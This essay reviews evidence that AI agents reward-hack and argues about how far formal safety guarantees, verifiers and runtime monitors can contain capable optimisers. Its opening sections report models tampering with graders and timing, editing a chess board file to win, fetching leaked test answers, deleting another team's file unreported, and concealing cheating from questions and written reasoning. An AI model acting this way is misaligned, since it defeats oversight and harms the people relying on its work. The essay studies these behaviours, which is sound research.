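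*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 searched the memory of the running test for the answer the grader had already calculated, returned that answer, and tampered with how the test measured time. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour matched the user's intentions, it answered no every time. o3 cheated in about 30% of runs on one set of research tasks, but in below 1% on a broader set. METR suspected that the difference arose partly because models could see the scoring code in the research tasks.

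*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. o3 never won a normal game, but in 88% of its runs it hacked the environment, for example by editing the file that stored the board. In Gwern's terms, the game appeared to be made of pieces but was really made of a text file. Ignorance of chess can't explain this result either, because o3 could treat the game as chess or as a file, and it used the description that let it win.

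Knowledge about tests can even help a model find the leak. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, then got the answers from the internet and decoded them.

So Gwern's account of hackers fits these models better than his account of ignorant optimisers does, because the models understand the abstraction and can look beneath it, as a human hacker can. One could defend the second account by applying it to the training process instead of the trained model. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, whether or not the designers wanted it. If exploiting a loophole in a training task earns a reward, training can produce a model that looks for loopholes, however well that model understands the rules. This explanation is plausible, but it implies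 that the behaviour depends on how developers design their training tasks, so different models should behave differently.

### How often models cheat

Optimisers do behave as if they had the hacker mindset. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the cheating test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing boundaries that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

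| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models (Google) | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so small differences between models mean little, but the margins can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. All the models faced the same scenarios with the same loopholes, so the presence of a leak doesn't determine whether a model will use it. Cheating doesn't simply increase with ability either, since some of the most capable models cheated least. Developers' choices probably account for much of the difference, although the figures don't show which choices.

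A low rate of cheating under one set of conditions may not hold under others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. On a new problem, with no teammate's work to look at, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

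The measured rate of cheating also depends on how much of it is detected. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the institute added that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either, so detecting it will probably require robust monitoring.

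## Do guarantees of AI safety fail where the model ends?

Tests of AI agents cover only the situations that testers set up, so some researchers would like a mathematical guarantee that a system is safe. The case against relying on such guarantees has four premises:

1. A safety guarantee is a statement about a model of the AI system and its surroundings.
2. The model omits features of the real system.
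3. Some of the omitted features bear on safety.
4. A strong optimiser or an adversary will reach the situations in which those features matter.

If all four hold, a guarantee can fail even though its proof contains no mistake. This happened when Spectre attacks extracted secrets from processors that computed every result correctly.

Andrew Dickson argues for most of this in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a model of a system meets a specification. One of Dickson's examples is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proofs did not cover the landing itself or the effects of a short circuit in the computer. An analysis cited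 by Dickson attributes about 20% of the risk to Mars missions to programming and software failures, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

Listing the features a model omits and dealing only with the dangerous ones is risky, for a reason the computer scientist Ed Felten explained in *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"* (2008), a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre. Companies used to send automatic emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own, presumably thinking that replies would do no harm. Then someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies. Some were bounced messages that still contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. Felten recommends removing such oddities even when nobody can see how they could do harm, because an attacker may be cleverer than the person who judged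 them harmless.

The fourth premise comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), an invented conversation between a security expert and a philanthropist. A program that takes one kilobyte of input has about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of them. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one. The expert adds that the important thing is "the optimization part", not the adversary, because a process that selects for particular outcomes can search places the designer never imagined.

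The advice in Yudkowsky's conversation is to make guarantees depend on fewer assumptions, not to abandon them. For example, instead of hiding a password file more carefully, a designer can store only scrambled versions that cannot be turned back into passwords, so someone who reads the file still can't log in. Similarly, AI developers can make a system stop and wait for approval after it has improved itself by a set amount. They should not rely on a guess about how fast it can improve.

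### What guaranteed safe AI proposes

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro took the opposite view in a 2023 paper, *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser with a proof that it cannot make dangerous sequences. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a way to apply proof to neural networks, whose workings are hard to read. A program analysed a small network that had learned to add, and generated Python code that did the same thing. Tegmark's team then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training set.

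*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the programme its general form, which has three components. A world model predicts what would happen if the AI produced a given output. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the output meets the specification, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit. The AI can act on the world only through outputs that pass this check. It may also have to supply the proof itself, since a simple trusted program can check a proof even if its source is untrusted.

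The programme's supporters accept that the guarantee concerns a model. Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can leave things out without being wrong. If a model specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, it omits the exact temperature, but any proof that relies on the limit still holds. Ammann calls this sound overapproximation, meaning that the model describes a range of possibilities wide enough to include what really happens.

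The verifier proves that P(harm) ≤ ε for every P in 𝒫, where 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions over what might happen and ε is the largest acceptable probability of harm. If the true distribution P* is in 𝒫, this limit applies to the real system, whatever else the model omits. ProSpeCT, the processor design that blocks Spectre, already uses this idea, since its proof holds whatever the branch predictor does.

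An omission is therefore dangerous only if it leaves the truth outside 𝒫. But widening 𝒫 reduces what can be proved. A model that allows anything to happen includes the truth, but it cannot support a useful guarantee.

Critics doubt that a workable middle exists for the most important threats. Dickson points out that an advanced simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Predicting the effects of a new virus, he adds, might require simulating a body for years. A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was narrower and included synthesisers that cannot make certain specified pathogens. That is much easier to prove, but the gap is then in the specification, because a list of known pathogens does not include new ones.

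Software raises the same problem. Another commenter on Dickson's essay asked how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in some database server on the internet through a series of innocent-looking requests. A program that affects nothing would meet this standard, but it would be useless. Omohundro answered that engineers should design systems they can verify, and that the aim is to protect infrastructure against attacks by AI. On this view, engineers should verify the server. This is a reasonable answer for new servers, but Omohundro conceded that older systems would remain vulnerable during a difficult transition.

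Dickson also says the programme promises that systems will never fail. Martinez Suñe replies that the programme does not rely on such a promise, since a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann gives the example of a proof that a component has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C.

Ammann's other line of defence is a monitor that compares the world with the model's predictions while the AI is running, and hands control to a more cautious system if they diverge. The monitor is useful when the model is wrong, which is the case the proof does not cover. One critic, commenting on Ammann's reply, overlooked this in calling monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". The monitor's main weakness is that it can detect problems only in what it measures. For example, a monitor that compared a processor's registers and memory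 with the specification would have found nothing wrong during a Spectre attack.

### Where verified systems have failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems with machine-checked proofs. Distributed systems are programs that run on several computers and have to keep their data consistent. The researchers read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

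So the models omitted things that mattered, which supports the second and third premises. But the study also supports verification. Protocols for keeping several computers consistent are notoriously hard to get right, and the proofs seem to have worked for them. The bugs clustered at the edges of the proofs, so Fonseca and colleagues could build a testing tool to target those edges, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs.

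Mathematics is a useful comparison because it has no physical surroundings to model. Many mathematicians now write proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that a reader still has to check whether the Lean statement matches the one the paper claims to prove. The post gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

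People would notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is easier to miss. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not said that it did. For one paper on a question open since 1960, the code proves a corollary instead.

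Checking the statement can be a large job. The company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Understanding what it proved requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. According to the post, the best evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. A safety specification would be harder to check, because people have no agreed definition of "harm" to compare it with.

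A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the argument written in the paper is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI may change the argument while producing code that Lean accepts. This matters to anyone who relies on the written explanation, but it need not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, provided that the Lean statement is faithful.

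Finally, the checker may be wrong. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the kernel, the small program that checks proofs, failed to inspect one part of certain definitions. The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker. nanoda did inspect that part, but a different bug let the same expression through.

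Lean's developers issued a fix an hour after receiving the report. By October they had a kernel, con-leche, with a proof that it accepts no contradictions. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), de Moura warns that bugs could remain in the compiler and other software that con-leche needs to run, so the developers also made a version in another language, Rust. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, had already shown that a bug outside the kernel, in how Lean cut up text, could make it display blue ticks beside a nonsensical proof.

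### Does anything search for the flaw?

A flaw may never cause trouble if nobody looks for it. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to Yudkowsky's use of computer security as a model for machine learning. He noted that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin most engineered systems. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model usually does little damage, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol may destroy its security. He also argued that security engineers face attackers from the start, while AI developers face an intelligent adversary only if they create one.

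The point about layers is a weak answer to the fourth premise. It shows that networks can keep working after changes nobody chose for their harmful effects, but so can Yudkowsky's program with 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs. Image classifiers, for example, often work despite random noise but still fail when someone makes tiny changes chosen to cause errors.

Pope's point about adversaries is stronger. One reply is that a system can find a flaw without being hostile, as the agents that tampered with their tests to get a higher score did. But models' cheating rates vary widely, which suggests that developers have some control over what a system searches for. Yudkowsky would probably agree with Pope about the goal. The 2017 conversation says that developers should never run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds, and should not rely on defences to make it fail. He and Pope disagree about how likely developers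 are to manage this.

Lean provides evidence for both sides. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, said in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a proof has to cover every case. The false Collatz disproof shows that cheating one is still possible. When people had AI models examine Lean's kernel in 2026, the models found several more bugs. But Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to.

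The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that every capable optimiser will find the flaw. An optimiser needs some reason to look where the flaw is, and the flaw must be useful to it. Dullien's password server had flaws that an attacker could reach but gain nothing from. The premise is much easier to defend when someone is attacking the system, or when exploiting the flaw earns a higher score.

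### How much a doubt about the model matters

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed how to include this kind of doubt in an estimate of risk. Their paper *Probing the Improbable* concerns very unlikely disasters, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. They pointed out that when an argument gives a tiny probability, the chance that the argument is mistaken may be far larger. If M means that the model is right, the total probability of failure is

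P(failure) = P(failure | M) × P(M) + P(failure | not M) × P(not M).

The following numbers are only illustrative. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of failure is one in a billion if the model is right. There is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and in that case a 10% chance of failure. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand, a million times the figure in the proof. If an optimiser seeks out the flaw, the 10% rises towards 100%, and the total approaches one in a hundred.

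Lowering the proven chance of failure to one in a trillion would barely reduce the total risk. Reducing the chance that the model is wrong from 1% to 0.1% would cut the total risk to a tenth of what it was, with or without an optimiser. A monitor would make failure less likely when the model is wrong, but an optimiser might find failures that the monitor can't detect.

The calculation also limits the argument against guarantees, because even if an optimiser exploits every flaw, the total chance of failure cannot be much more than the 1% chance that the model is wrong. A 1% risk is a large improvement for a system that would otherwise probably fail under attack, but it is still far too high if failure would kill millions of people. Running many copies of the system does not spread the risk, because they all depend on the same model and could all fail together.

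### Where the work stands in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British research funding agency ARIA. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, it has £59 million. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The purpose was to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

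Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, explains that ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools for modelling and proof because general AI models improved faster than expected. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

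This is a retreat towards the kind of system that Dickson thought verification could handle, and verification has worked on such systems before. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, tested verified software on real machines, including a crewed helicopter. The software, which included the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. The main obstacle was that proofs took far more work as systems grew, but AI has changed that. For example, Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines.

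Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the wider programme, also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for working on the safety of AI itself. A verified firewall can keep an AI system from breaking into a power station, but not from persuading an employee to let it in, unless the formal model includes the employee.

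Even when proofs become easier to produce, people still have to check what the proofs assume. Ammann writes that as verification grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA is therefore funding tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases, and research on how an outsider can know that a proof describes the system in use. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. One question it leaves open is whether the AI models that help write the specifications will remain reliable enough for the work.
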